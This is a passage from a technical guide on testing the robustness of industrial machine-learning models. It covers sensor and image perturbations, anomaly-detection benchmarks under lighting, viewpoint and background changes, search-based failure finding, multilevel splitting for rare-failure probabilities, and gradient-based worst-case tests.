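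The researchers had also tried to predict whether a given fault would harm a model from a dataset's characteristics, such as the length of the series and the similarity between categories. For swapped readings in the model factory, the predictions for the neural networks were right in 12% to 43% of cases, which is worse than a coin toss. They concluded that nothing can replace running the test.

Benedick and colleagues studied one sensor at a time and removed readings at random, which is the easiest kind of loss to repair. The later SensorFault-Bench removes a continuous stretch from all sensors at once. For most models on the transformer and road data, either this fault or a stuck sensor was the worst of the eight faults. The newer benchmarks also cover faults in the sensors themselves and include several sensors whose readings depend on each other. Windmann and colleagues also found that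 robustness varied greatly from one dataset to the next, which was the main lesson of the 2021 study.

### Adapting the test to soft sensors and fault diagnosis

The same procedure works for a soft sensor, with the laboratory value replacing the future reading. The tester disturbs the inputs and leaves the laboratory value as recorded. Where laboratory samples are scarce, the tester can measure how far the estimate moves on unlabelled data and measure the error on the few labelled samples.

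Fault diagnosis needs more care because a disturbance can change the correct diagnosis. If the model's categories include "sensor defective", a flat signal should change its diagnosis. If they include only machine conditions, the diagnosis should stay the same. In that case, the most dangerous sensor faults are those that make a damaged machine look healthy.

Suppose a model reports bearing damage when vibration exceeds 4 mm/s, and the sensor has lost 30% of its gain. The sensor then reads 3.5 mm/s for a damaged bearing that vibrates at 5 mm/s, and the model misses the damage. Lost gain can only lower the readings, so it causes missed damage but no false alarms, while added noise tends to cause false alarms. As at the scratch station, overall accuracy can stay high despite such misses, so the tester should report missed damage and false alarms separately for each sensor fault.

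## Testing models that inspect images

A tester can disturb the input of an image inspection model by altering a stored picture in software, or by changing the lamp, lens or fixture and photographing the part again. Altering pictures in software is far cheaper, so most published tests use this method, but researchers disagree about how well the results predict a model's behavior with a real camera.

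### How a detector learns from good parts alone

Factories make many good parts and few defective ones, and nobody can list every future defect in advance. Engineers therefore often use an anomaly detector, a model that learns only from pictures of good parts and gives a high score to anything that looks different. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SuperAD*, describe one of the simplest kinds, which relies on a memory bank:

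1. A network with prior training on a large collection of general images converts each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its edges, texture and shape.
2. The engineer stores the features of some good parts. SuperAD stores 16 reference pictures per product and selects them to cover as much of the normal variety as possible.
3. For each patch of a new picture, the detector finds the most similar patch in the memory bank. The distance between the two is the patch's anomaly score.
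4. The scores of all the patches form an anomaly map, and the station compares a summary of the map, such as its highest value, with a threshold.

Suppose each patch has only two features, the memory bank holds the patches (5, 2) and (6, 3), and the distance threshold is 2. A new patch of clean metal at (5.3, 2.4) is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so it passes. A scratch at (8, 7) is 4.5 away, so the station rejects the part. Under a dim lamp, the clean metal might move to (3, 1.2), which is 2.2 away, and the station would reject a good part. The scratch might move to (6.5, 4.2), which is 1.3 away, and the station would accept the scratched part.

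Dim light can therefore cause both kinds of error. In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned about false rejects caused by ageing lamps and stray light, because any unfamiliar change tends to increase an image's distance from normal.

Other detectors measure distance differently. Reconstruction methods redraw the picture as a good part would look and compare the result with the original. In distillation methods, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network on good parts, and the score is high where their outputs differ. Flow models estimate how probable the features of each patch are. All of these methods define "normal" by the training pictures, including their lighting and camera position.

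### Image perturbations and their causes

The table lists nine common perturbations. A tester can produce each of them in either way.

| Perturbation | Typical cause in a plant | In software | At the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Too little light, high camera gain | Add random values to the pixels | Dim the lamp and raise the gain |
| Defocus blur | Loose lens, parts of varying height | Spread each pixel over a small disc | Turn the focus ring or put a shim under the part |
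| Motion blur | Faster belt, longer exposure | Average the pixels along a line | Speed up the belt or lengthen the exposure |
| Exposure | Ageing lamp, dirty lens, sunlight | Multiply the light values | Dim or brighten the lamp |
| Colour | Replacement lamp of a different tint | Scale red, green and blue separately | Change the lamp or add a filter |
| Compression | Smaller files to save storage or network capacity | Save the picture at lower quality | Change the station's file settings |
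| Rotation | Worn fixture, twisted camera | Rotate the picture | Turn the part or the camera |
| Scale | Slipped camera mount | Shrink or enlarge the picture | Move the camera |
| Background | New tray, stained belt | Cut out the part and paste it onto another picture | Change the tray |

Software can reproduce compression exactly, because the plant also compresses images in software. It can only approximate the other perturbations, so simulating them takes some care.

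An image dimmed in software usually has less noise than one taken in dimmer light. If a pixel collects 10,000 units of light, random variation in the light itself has a standard deviation of about 100, or 1%. Multiplying the image by 0.25 reduces the signal to 2,500 and the standard deviation to 25, which is still 1%. A real lamp at a quarter of its brightness would also give 2,500 units, but with a standard deviation of 50, or 2%. The tester should therefore add noise with a standard deviation of 43 to the software-dimmed image (25² + 43² is about 50²).

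The length of motion blur in pixels is the object's speed multiplied by the exposure time and divided by the width that one pixel covers. A belt running at 0.5 m/s moves 0.5 mm during a 1 ms exposure, which blurs the image by five pixels if each pixel covers 0.1 mm. The tester can therefore calculate the realistic range of blur from the belt's speed settings.

Rotating an image in software simulates a rotated camera well but a rotated part poorly, because the highlights and shadows rotate with the rest of the image. When a real part turns in its fixture, the lamp stays still, so a scratch that glinted before may no longer do so.

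Public datasets consist of finished pictures, so researchers who reuse them have to simulate changes in software. Baitieva's supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) groups these changes by their cause in the plant. Blur and noise represent motion or a poor camera; artificial shadows and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation represent lighting; and a third group represents camera position. Each test picture received one or two changes from different groups. Brightness ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original, much wider than the range of 0.85 to 1.10 in the scratch station's log.

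### Real changes of lighting

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for which the machine-vision company MVTec varied the lighting while taking the pictures. It contains more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of product, including sheet metal, fabric and glass vials. Detectors learn from pictures of good parts under regular light. One test set uses the same light, and a second shows the same scenes under lighting chosen at random for each picture from four to six conditions. Because the scenes match, the difference between the two scores is almost entirely due to the light.

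The table gives pixel-level F1 scores at a fixed threshold, so to score well, a detector has to mark the defect's area correctly as well as reject the part.

| Detector | Regular light | Mixed light | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
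| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues quote a different figure for MSFlow, a fall of 51.1%, apparently from the results in the dataset paper. This figure is for another score, AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defect's area the detector marks, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly marks few good pixels. The 51.1% must be a relative fall, because no detector in the dataset paper reached an average of 60%, and a loss of 51.1 points would have left MSFlow with less than 9%.

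Newer detectors have outperformed the baselines from the dataset paper, which are in the first four rows. The last two rows are entries in a competition that Heckler-Kram and colleagues organised in 2025. ISVL scored more than twice as high under mixed light as any baseline did under regular light. PatchCore's small relative fall does not show that it is robust, because it marked hardly any defects correctly in either test.

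Entrants in the competition could download labelled pictures of good and defective products under every lighting condition, and Zhang and colleagues used them to set SuperAD's threshold. A plant's task is harder in this respect, because it has no labelled pictures of defects under future lighting. Heckler-Kram and colleagues also note that no entrant stated how much time or memory their method needed, although all used large images and several used large networks.

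SuperAD's F1 score fell by 10% on average, but this average hides large differences between products. The score was practically unchanged on rice, walnuts and sheet metal, but fell from 77.4% to 65.3% on fabric, from 13.7% to 6.7% on wall plugs and from 17.3% to 1.9% on cans. The last three products account for 95% of the total loss, so a manufacturer of cans could not use the average to judge how the model would perform on its own product.

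Which version of a model is more robust can also depend on the score used. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) retested a detector on which several competition entries were based, and reported the results separately for each lighting condition. One version of the detector summarised the normal appearance of a picture in a single prototype, and another used six. Overexposure changed the scores of both by about a point or less. Under one of the other lighting changes, AUROC for whole pictures fell by 1.7 points with six prototypes and 5.1 with one, while AU-PRO fell by 9.3 points with six and 4.3 with one. The six-prototype version was therefore more robust for deciding whether to reject a part, and the single-prototype version for showing where the defect is. The comparison rests on a single training run of each version, and the same condition name can stand for different lighting changes on different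 products.

### Changes of viewpoint

Whether a scratch is visible may depend on the viewing angle and the position of the lamp. To study this, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, built a rig with one camera, five lamps and a motorised turntable. Their benchmark, M²AD, contains 119,880 pictures of 999 objects, each photographed from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings.

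Dinomaly, one of the strongest recent detectors, had an AUROC of 99.6% on the older MVTec AD benchmark but 81.3% on M²AD. The 18-point drop reflects different objects and smaller defects as well as changes in viewpoint and lighting. M²AD's pictures of good objects also cover all the viewpoint and lighting settings, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a detector can handle a wide range of normal appearances, rather than changes that occur after training, such as the ageing of an inspection station's lamp.

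Before calculating the 81.3%, Cao and colleagues removed pictures whose defects were not reliably detectable. They trained a separate network on labelled defects and discarded a defective picture if the network had low confidence or marked the wrong area. This filter removed about a quarter of the defective pictures. It makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but in a plant the camera would still photograph such parts. The filter may also have removed defects that an inspector would have seen, because it relied on a network rather than people.

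A second test in the same paper kept all 120 pictures of each object. Doubling the width and height of the input images raised Dinomaly's AUROC from 83.0% to 88.3%, and combining the scores of all the pictures of an object raised it further, to 93.0%. A plant that needs to detect fine scratches may therefore gain more from a second camera or lamp than from a new model.

AeBAD, a set of photographs of aircraft engine blades, allows a cleaner comparison because it separates real changes of background, lighting and viewpoint. Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, compare AUROC values for whole pictures:

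| Detector | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| MiniMaxAD | 86.3% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Diaz-Bone and colleagues' extension of MMR | 88.5% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 82.1% |

New lighting and backgrounds did little harm, while a new viewpoint lowered most detectors' scores by 6 to 15 points. The extension of MMR now has the best average, but the older MiniMaxAD still scores higher from a new viewpoint. Some scores rose under changed conditions, perhaps because the defects in those pictures were easier to find. AeBAD's groups are contrasting sets rather than matched pairs, so differences of one or two points mean little.

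### Replaced backgrounds

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also used software to alter the older MVTec AD benchmark, cutting out the objects and placing them on random textures, such as might come from a photograph of a wall. They report in the text that six detectors lost 1.7 to 16 points, but the losses calculated from the averages in their table are 1.8 to 16.8 points. The scores appear to be pixel-level AUROC values.

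| Detector | Original | New backgrounds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1% | 96.3% | 1.8 |
| PaDiM | 96.9% | 88.3% | 8.6 |
| PatchCore | 98.2% | 89.1% | 9.1 |
| Reverse Distillation | 97.4% | 80.9% | 16.5 |
| FRE | 97.3% | 80.8% | 16.5 |
| MMR | 97.2% | 80.5% | 16.8 |

All six detectors scored within 1.3 points of each other on the original images, so the ordinary test did not reveal their differences in robustness. U-Flow is a flow model, like MSFlow, which did badly under changed lighting. A detector's type is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness, although the two results come from different products. Even U-Flow lost 11 points on transistors.

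Much of the harm came from false alarms in the background, which a plant can prevent by ignoring everything outside the part's outline. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did this with automatically generated masks. They did not use masks for transistors, where a defect can be a missing component. A mask may treat the missing component's place as background and hide the defect.

### Missing and misplaced parts

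In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as two pins in a compartment meant for one. Using software, they darkened the images by multiplying all pixel values by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, or shrank them by 5%, 10% or 15% and filled the border by repeating the edge pixels. They avoided brightening and enlarging because these can erase a component or push it out of the frame, which changes the correct answer.

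The researchers randomly applied one of the six changes, or none, to each picture and repeated the draw 100 times. They calculated the AUROC within each of the six altered conditions and then over the mixture.

| Detector | Unaltered pictures | Each altered condition separately, averaged | All conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
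| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

A uniform shift in scores can show up in an AUROC from mixed conditions but not in one from a single condition, because only the mixed AUROC compares a darkened good part with a defective part in normal light. The difference between the last two columns shows how much a plant could gain from a separate threshold for each condition. For SALAD, this is 23 of the 34 points it lost. CSAD lost most of its points within each condition, where a new threshold can't help, so a plant using it has to keep the lighting and camera position constant.

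Efe and Temizel trained a classifier to tell pictures of good products from edited copies that show rule violations, rather than to measure distance from normal pictures. A language model proposed 20 violations for each product, and an image editor added them to the pictures. The classifier's anomaly score is one minus the total probability it gives to the normal classes, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for two normal classes give a score of 0.1. Efe and Temizel suspect that the classifier is robust because it compares two possibilities, normal and anomalous, seen under the same conditions, but they did not isolate the cause. They concede that CSAD or SALAD may be better where lighting and camera position stay as they were in training.

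The test conditions were harsher than those in many plants. If the pixel values are stored on the usual gamma curve, multiplying them by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 is equivalent to dimming the lamps to about 61%, 33% and 13% of their brightness. Shrinking the picture by 5% is equivalent to moving a camera from 400 mm to 421 mm, while the allowed range at the scratch station is only 395 to 405 mm. CSAD's average loss may therefore be a poor guide to the loss at a station with a rigid camera mount.

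### Results on production data

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) compares eight detectors on several datasets, some from real production. The researchers work at the car parts supplier Valeo and at Intel. Alongside AUROC, they report the share of good parts that a station passes when it is allowed to miss 2% of the defective ones, which the car parts industry can use directly.

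On VAD, a set of 5,000 production images with more than 20 types of defect, PatchCore had the highest AUROC, 88.0%, but would have passed only 16.5% of the good parts. On a line that makes 10,000 good parts a day, people would have to recheck 8,350. None of the eight detectors passed more than 28% of the good parts. GLASS, which reaches about 99.9% AUROC on MVTec AD, scored 79.2% on VAD and passed 10.3% of the good parts.

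These tests use harder data but no perturbations, so they don't measure robustness. They do show that a detector can be inadequate before anything at the station changes, so a plant should measure the detector's performance on unperturbed images of its own parts before testing it with perturbations. Baitieva and colleagues also criticise the common practice of cropping test images to the centre. Cropping removes false alarms near the edges, but if a part has shifted in its fixture, its defect may fall outside the crop.

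### Models that read images and text

Some inspection stations now use models that answer written questions about a picture. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models of this kind, mostly with no more than 4 billion parameters, which can run on a computer beside the line. Its test set has 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open questions about 410 pictures from two public datasets. GPT-5 drafted the questions and answers, and 12 experts spent about 560 hours checking them. The researchers asked the same questions again after applying motion blur to a random half of the pictures and low light to the other half.

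The best small models did better than GPT-5 Nano, an older small model from OpenAI, but were still not good enough for safety-critical inspection. Arunan and colleagues report that the models repeatedly missed fine details, especially in degraded pictures, gave incomplete answers, and invented answers to questions that could not be answered from the picture.

The wording of the question can act as a perturbation. One model correctly described frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but replied that everything was intact when asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects. A tester should therefore try several wordings for each picture, including leading ones, or fix the wording so that operators cannot change it.

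RobustMAD's design limits comparisons between disturbances in two ways. Each picture has either blur or low light, never both, so RobustMAD measures the two effects on different pictures. Each picture also has 29 questions, so the thousands of questions provide much less independent evidence than the same number of questions about separate pictures would.

### Can software replace the camera?

Researchers have long tested these models by altering images in software. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) applied brightness, contrast, defocus blur and random noise to MVTec AD at a single medium strength. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) also used four kinds of corruption, and its method performed best on all but contrast. Software changes cost almost nothing, produce perfectly matched pairs of original and altered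 images, and can be repeated exactly by anyone. A tester can also generate enough of them to search for rare failures.

Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, object that such changes often fail to capture the complexity of real variation. Their benchmark, RobustAD, therefore uses photographs taken with different lighting, object poses and backgrounds. It covers circuit boards, metal parts and piles of packets, according to Pemula's supplement to the paper (2025). Efe and Temizel accept the objection and make no claim about real changes in capture conditions. Other groups have also varied the conditions in which they take photographs. *RAD* (2024) contains photographs of foreign objects on work surfaces, with uneven light and blur, while Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in a separate benchmark also called *RAD*, used a robot to vary the viewpoint. Heckler-Kram and colleagues used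 software changes in their 2024 competition and real lighting changes in 2025.

Software-generated and real background changes can give very different results. Reverse Distillation lost 16.5 points when Diaz-Bone and colleagues pasted new backgrounds behind the objects. On AeBAD, where the backgrounds really changed, its AU-PRO stayed at 86.4%. The products and scores differ, so the software may not explain the whole gap, but a random texture behind a capsule is probably a bigger change than occurs on most production lines. Software dimming without added noise, by contrast, makes a model look too good.

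*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that robustness to existing collections of synthetic corruptions doesn't always predict robustness to natural changes, but that a better-chosen collection predicts it more closely. The collection should cover several categories of corruption and balance them, so that five types of noise don't outweigh one type of blur.

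If a model fails a software test that simulates a disturbance, engineers have good reason to investigate, even if the simulation is crude. A pass is weaker evidence, because real lighting may add noise, glare or a shadow that the software left out. If the plant can easily produce the disturbance at the camera, passing the software test should not be enough to approve the model for it.

### Training on the test's own perturbations

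Engineers often augment the training pictures with darkened, blurred or rotated copies. This can make a model more robust, so it is worth doing. But if the same function generates both the training copies and the test pictures, the test score will be too high, because the model may have learned to handle that function's changes but not those caused by an old lamp. Efe and Temizel also attribute this warning to RobustAD.

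They checked for the effect by training their classifier twice, once on pictures that varied in brightness and scale over the same ranges as the test, and once without this variation.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | All conditions mixed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the test's perturbations | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 |
| Without them | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 |

The overlap raised both scores by about 1.7 points but hardly affected the loss, so it can't explain why the classifier was robust. The version without overlap still trained on blur and noise, which may have helped. Other models could depend much more on the overlap, which only a second training run of this kind would reveal.

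A plant that cannot train the model twice can withhold one kind of disturbance from training, or test with pictures taken by the inspection camera. It should also divide the parts between training and testing before generating altered copies of their pictures. If software makes ten copies of a picture of one scratched housing and seven end up in the training data, the other three test the model on a scratch it was trained on.

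### Checking the software against re-photographed parts

A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a software perturbation is realistic enough for a particular station. For the scratch station's lamp, the procedure could be:

1. Choose 20 scratched and 20 good housings that cover the usual variety, without looking at their scores.
2. Put each housing in the fixture and photograph it twice at nominal brightness.
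3. Without moving it, dim the lamp to 85% and photograph it again.
4. Darken the first picture in software to the same 85%.
5. Run the frozen model on all four pictures and subtract the first picture's score from the other three.

The lamp itself should be dimmed, if possible. A shorter exposure also darkens the picture, but it reduces daylight from a nearby window as well, which an ageing lamp does not. Here are some invented results, with the station rejecting at 0.50 as before:

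| Picture | Average change, scratched | Average change, good | Changed verdicts out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second picture at nominal brightness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Darkened in software | −0.06 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Taken under the dimmed lamp | −0.12 | +0.04 | 5 |

The second nominal picture shows how much the scores vary when nothing changes. They hardly vary, so the other differences are real effects of the light. On scratched parts, the software version lowers the scores only half as much as the real lamp does. If the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.05 from part to part, the average difference over 20 parts is uncertain by about 0.02, well below the gap of 0.06. On good parts, the software lowers the scores slightly, while the real lamp raises them. Noise would explain this, since the model could mistake grainy metal for fine scratches.

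The tester would then add noise to the function and compare again, using parts that were not used in the adjustment. This comparison should cover individual parts as well as averages. If the software lowers the scores of deep scratches and the real lamp lowers those of shallow ones, the averages can agree even though the model will miss different scratched parts in each case.

Twenty scratched parts are too few to estimate a detection rate, so the check only establishes whether the software version is good enough for the full test. If the two versions agree, the tester can apply the function to all 1,000 stored pictures at every severity. If no adjustment makes them agree, the tester has to photograph the full set of test parts again. This is likely for a tilted lamp or a crooked part because the reflections move.

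## Searching for rare and worst-case failures

Tests at fixed severities or with random noise find common failures, but they easily miss one that needs an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a reflection of a certain colour at the edge of a screw. If one random perturbation in a million makes a model fail, a tester needs about three million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure (the 3/*n* rule in reverse). Measuring the failure probability takes far more trials. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a probability of 10⁻ʳ requires about 10ʳ⁺² random samples for an error of 10%, or 100 million in this example. For one picture, at 20 milliseconds per model run, three million trials take 17 hours and 100 million take 23 days.

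Testing on a grid can also miss rare failures. Seven perturbation parameters at ten levels each make ten million settings, and repeating the grid will not reveal a failure that occurs only between two levels.

Faster methods use the model's score as well as its decision. If a perturbation lowers a scratched part's score from 0.90 to 0.55, the station still rejects the part, but the tester learns that a stronger perturbation of the same kind might make the station accept it.

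### Search-based testing of laptop robots

The Danish Technological Institute develops robots that refurbish used laptops. A vision model finds the screws for the robot to remove, and a mistake can damage the laptop. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj et al., 2026) tested three such models with PROBE, which searches for small changes to an image that make a model fail.

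PROBE adds a soft-edged spot of colour to the picture. Seven numbers describe the spot: its two coordinates, its radius (8 to 80 pixels), the softness of its edge, and the change in blue, green and red (up to 48 of 255 levels either way). Its centre must lie within five pixels of a labelled object. The search tries to minimise three quantities together:

- the model's average confidence in its detections of the correct class
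- the average overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones, measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together
- the size of the perturbation, which is the share of the picture it covers multiplied by its relative strength

Without the third objective, the search would simply favour big, strong spots. PROBE uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, which works as follows:

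1. Create 40 random spots and run the model on each altered picture.
2. Rank the spots. One spot beats another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on one. Between spots that don't beat each other, prefer those least like the rest.
3. Make new spots by mixing the numbers of good ones and changing some at random.
4. Keep the best 40 and repeat, for 500 generations in all.

The search takes 20,000 model runs per picture and returns up to 40 spots, each a different compromise between small size and great harm. Isaku and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 802 pictures and gave random search the same number of model runs.

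| Model's training pictures | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random search | Size of failing spots, PROBE | Size of failing spots, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Screws with fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.004 | 0.015 |

PROBE found roughly three to seven times as many failures, using smaller spots. The percentages are shares of the spots the search returned, so they don't predict how often the robot will fail. The search looked for harmful spots, but it also kept tiny harmless ones because they scored well on size.

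The first two models mostly gave objects the wrong class, while the third mostly put the bounding box in the wrong place, and this difference helps engineers decide what to repair. Someone should still look at the failing images. The three colour channels vary independently, so some spots may have tints that no lamp in the workshop produces.

### Trying old failures on a new model

Reusing the perturbations from the last search would avoid the heavy computation of searching again after every update. Isaku and colleagues tried this on 25 pictures that none of the models had seen in training. The table shows how often PROBE's perturbations made each model fail.

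| Model under test | Search on black-screw model | Search on other-objects model | Search on fixtures model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 42.9% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| Screws and other objects | 16.6% | 37.3% | 8.3% |
| Screws with fixtures | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15.2% |

Perturbations found for one model often cause failures in another, and in every pairing they did so more often than perturbations from random search. But if a model passes a test that reuses another model's perturbations, that is only weak evidence that it is robust. An engineer who replaced the black-screw model with the fixtures model and reran the old perturbations would see only 0.8% of them cause failures, while a new search would reach a failure rate of 15.2%. The old set is useful as a quick first check, and a new search should follow if the model passes.

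All three models also failed more often on these pictures than on the 802, which came from their training data. The two sets contain different scenes, so training may not explain the whole difference, but a plant should search for failures on pictures the model was not trained on.

### Expected relations between outputs

A metamorphic relation is an expected relation between a model's outputs for two related inputs. It lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer for either input. According to ISO/IEC's draft standard on statistical methods, such tests work on unlabelled data because they only compare outputs.

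Isaku and colleagues checked perturbations that had not caused a failure against two relations, which require the model's confidence and the IoU each to change by no more than 0.05. The black-screw model broke the confidence relation in 17.8% of these cases and the IoU relation in 10.5%. The other-objects model broke them in 9.8% and 17.5%, and the fixtures model in 0.9% and 0.02%. In one violation, the IoU falls from 0.92 to 0.78. The model still finds the screw, but a screwdriver aimed at the centre of the box may miss it.

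These relations used labels, since the IoU compares each box with the correct one. A plant with unlabelled pictures can instead compare the boxes predicted before and after the perturbation. The limit of 0.05 is a choice that Isaku and colleagues leave to domain experts. On an inspection station, the limit should be stricter if many parts have thin margins.

Some relations require the output to change. If a dryer's inlet air gets hotter and nothing else changes, a soft sensor's moisture estimate should fall. A soft sensor that returns 12% for every batch would pass any stability test, but it would fail a test that requires the estimate to drop by at least 0.1 percentage points per degree.

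### Multilevel splitting

A search finds failures but can't tell a plant how likely they are. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability by dividing a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For one picture of a scratched housing, the steps are:

1. Decide how likely each perturbation is, for example from the plant's records of brightness and blur, and draw 1,000 at random.
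2. Run the model on all 1,000 altered pictures and find the score that the lowest 100 fall below. This is the first level.
3. Discard the other 900 perturbations and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy in many small random steps. Undo any step that lifts the score back above the level, and accept the rest in such a way that likely perturbations remain more common than unlikely ones.
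5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the station's threshold of 0.50.

The probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each round. Here are some invented levels:

| Round | Score below | Share of the 1,000 that gets there | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
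| 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Each share after the first is a conditional probability. The second row, for example, gives the chance that a score is below 0.78 given that it is below 0.84. The product of the six shares is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, although no round involved estimating a probability smaller than one in ten. If 300 of the 1,000 scores had fallen below 0.50 in the last round, the product would have been 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

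With 100 small steps per copy, the six rounds take 1,000 + 5 × 100,000 = 501,000 model runs. Each round adds a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so the relative error of the product is about √(6 × 0.009) = 23%, or somewhat more in practice because the copies resemble one another. Random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error. The advantage of splitting grows as failures get rarer. For a probability of 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 1.1 million runs to reach an error of 33%, compared with about nine trillion for random sampling.

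Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 requirements for the network, 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while random sampling, with ten billion samples per requirement, missed the eight with the rarest violations. A typical run of splitting took three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

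The method can miss an isolated group of failures if none of the early survivors lies near it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate very inaccurate. The estimate also depends on the distribution chosen in step 1. If the plant's records understate how often the lens gets dirty, the estimate will be too low no matter how many samples the tester uses.

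Each result also applies to only one picture. Suppose a tester runs the method on 50 scratched parts and finds a failure probability of one in a million for 49 of them and 2% for the last. The average is about 4 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the one part with a thin margin, so estimating the other 49 more precisely would barely change it.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide whether to approve a network, which passes if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. The statistical guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, not only in the limit of infinitely many. According to ISO/IEC's draft, which describes the same approach, such methods are not sound, meaning that they can produce counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist.

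### Gradient-based worst cases

A tester with access to the model's internals can use its gradient to find failures faster. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the largest permitted amount in the direction that worsens the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Researchers call both methods adversarial attacks.

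A simple model shows why these changes do so much more harm than noise. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01. If every change lowers the score, it falls by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001. The worst case therefore moves the score a hundred times as far as noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

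ISO/IEC's draft measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under a fixed maximum perturbation. The limit has to be reported with the result, because a model with 5% errors at a limit of one grey level is much less robust than one with 5% at eight. A projected gradient descent (PGD) test with 40 steps takes roughly as much computation as 120 model runs per picture. A tester without access to the model's internals can estimate the gradient from its outputs, but the simplest method takes two model runs per pixel.

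A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that when one attack fails, another might still succeed. Some training methods even hide the gradient, so an attack fails although harmful changes still exist.

#### Do worst cases matter on a closed line?

On an ordinary production line, image disturbances arise by chance and are not calculated pixel by pixel to do the most harm. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that worst-case measures can be inappropriate for such disturbances. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise consider the probability of failure more relevant than the worst case to most practical uses, because many users only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level.

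Other researchers search for worst cases even where there is no attacker. *MiniFool* (2025) does this for networks that classify particle physics events, to find out how easily small changes alter a decision. It acknowledges that the success rate of attacks is hard to interpret statistically and physically. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, see attacks as a serious threat to manufacturing, but their worked example is an intruder who disguises malicious network traffic, which differs from a change such as an ageing lamp.

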